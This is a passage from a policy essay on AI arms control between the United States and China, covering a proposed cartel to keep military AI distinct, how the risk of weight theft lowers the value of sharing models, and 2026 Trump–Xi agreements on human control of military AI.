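In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe think a general treaty to control AI would fail. Civilian and military AI look alike, and AI is used throughout the economy, so inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal industrial and military secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's conventional forces.

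They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips, or require them to explain their decisions in terms people can check. States have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground, so anyone could tell them apart.

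The cartel would share military AI only with outsiders that followed its rules. Vaynman and Volpe compare it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restricted nuclear exports to countries such as India, and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, through which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep others from getting the bomb. Iran had accepted safeguards under that treaty before it sought the ability to make weapons, which made its work harder to hide.

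They argue that companies would join to win government contracts, get help with compliance costs, or avoid being excluded from markets. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year outside it.

Vaynman and Volpe set demanding conditions for their cartel. A member that cheats must not gain a large advantage or keep it secret for long, and reaching AGI first must not let one state eliminate its adversaries. Expected theft helps limit the advantage from cheating, because a member whose model soon leaks can't stay ahead for long. But it also weakens the cartel's influence over outsiders, who have little reason to accept rules in return for something they can steal, or download from a Chinese developer a few months later.

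### What needs strong security first

The same difficulty affects any bargain in which the leader trades its model for something. If a model is worth *V* to the laggard, and the laggard has a chance *p* of stealing it anyway, the offer of the model is worth only about

(1 − *p*) × *V*.

With *V* at 100 and an 80% chance of theft, the offer is worth 20 to the laggard, which would be little in return for letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres. If security reduces the chance of theft to 10%, the offer is worth 90. A leader that wants to exchange weights or access for inspections therefore has to secure the weights first. Supervised access also needs protection against distillation, because the laggard could otherwise copy much of the capability it was supposed to borrow.

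Safety knowledge is different because the leader benefits if the laggard uses it, whether it was shared or stolen. A method for testing whether a model obeys its operators needs little protection, unless it also makes models more capable or reveals how to get around the leader's safeguards. Promises of restraint also don't depend on secure weights.

A laggard may act before the new security shuts it out. The leader would therefore do better to agree on the terms of sharing before that security is in place, even though its offer is worth less while the laggard can still steal the weights.

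Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy that would prepare for such bargains without committing to any. The United States would invest in sharing the benefits of AI and in technology to verify possible agreements. A country can share benefits such as new medicines without giving away weights, so it could offer them whether or not its laboratories were secure. They might make a poor country more content, but they would do little to reassure a government that fears American power.

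### The case against both

The most obvious objection to sharing is that it arms a rival. Mueller warns that sharing technology can make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. If the Chinese government received the best American model, it could start looking for flaws in American networks the same day, and it would still have the same reasons for wanting Taiwan. It could also use the money it saved on training to buy more chips to run its copy.

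Tolerating theft strengthens the rival, as deliberate sharing does, but the leader gets nothing in return. It also gives the rival's government a reason to fund more theft. Other states would conclude that stealing models is worthwhile, and companies might spend less on models they expected to be stolen. The leader cannot easily get credit for its tolerance. If it says nothing, the thief may think the theft went unnoticed and expect punishment if caught. The leader could tell the thief, but it would then be giving the model away without asking for anything.

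Someone who thinks leakage is stabilizing can answer that the laggard will arm itself anyway, and that a frightened laggard is more dangerous than a strong one. This is a fair reply if the alternative is a lasting American monopoly, but it is weak at present because China's published models are so close behind. Sharing weights now would change little, so it would not be worth the political difficulty. If the American lead became large enough to frighten Beijing, sharing would matter a great deal, but the United States would then have far more to give up.

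I think the case for sharing safety methods is much better than the case for sharing capability, because safety methods reduce the risk of an accident on both sides and add less to the rival's power. The history of nuclear locks supports this, although the Clinton administration judged that giving China even the locks would reveal too much.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and China have begun to talk about AI risks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

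Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). jacquesthibs recounts that Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on the "joint guardrails".

The only specific guardrail came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that humans should always take part in military decisions involving it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026) finds little of substance in Trump's account of the trip beyond a joint statement.

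Neither government has said that the guardrails cover sharing models or stealing weights, and American policy at the time made sharing seem unlikely. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that the two leaders had not discussed spying allegations involving the chipmaker Nvidia.

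A rule that keeps humans in military decisions could still make a stolen model less dangerous, because it would apply to the thief's copy as much as to the original. But each side would have to trust the other to comply, since checking would mean looking inside military networks. The incident channel may be more useful. If someone used a stolen American model to attack a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing within hours that it was not responsible, though it might first have to admit that the model had been stolen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
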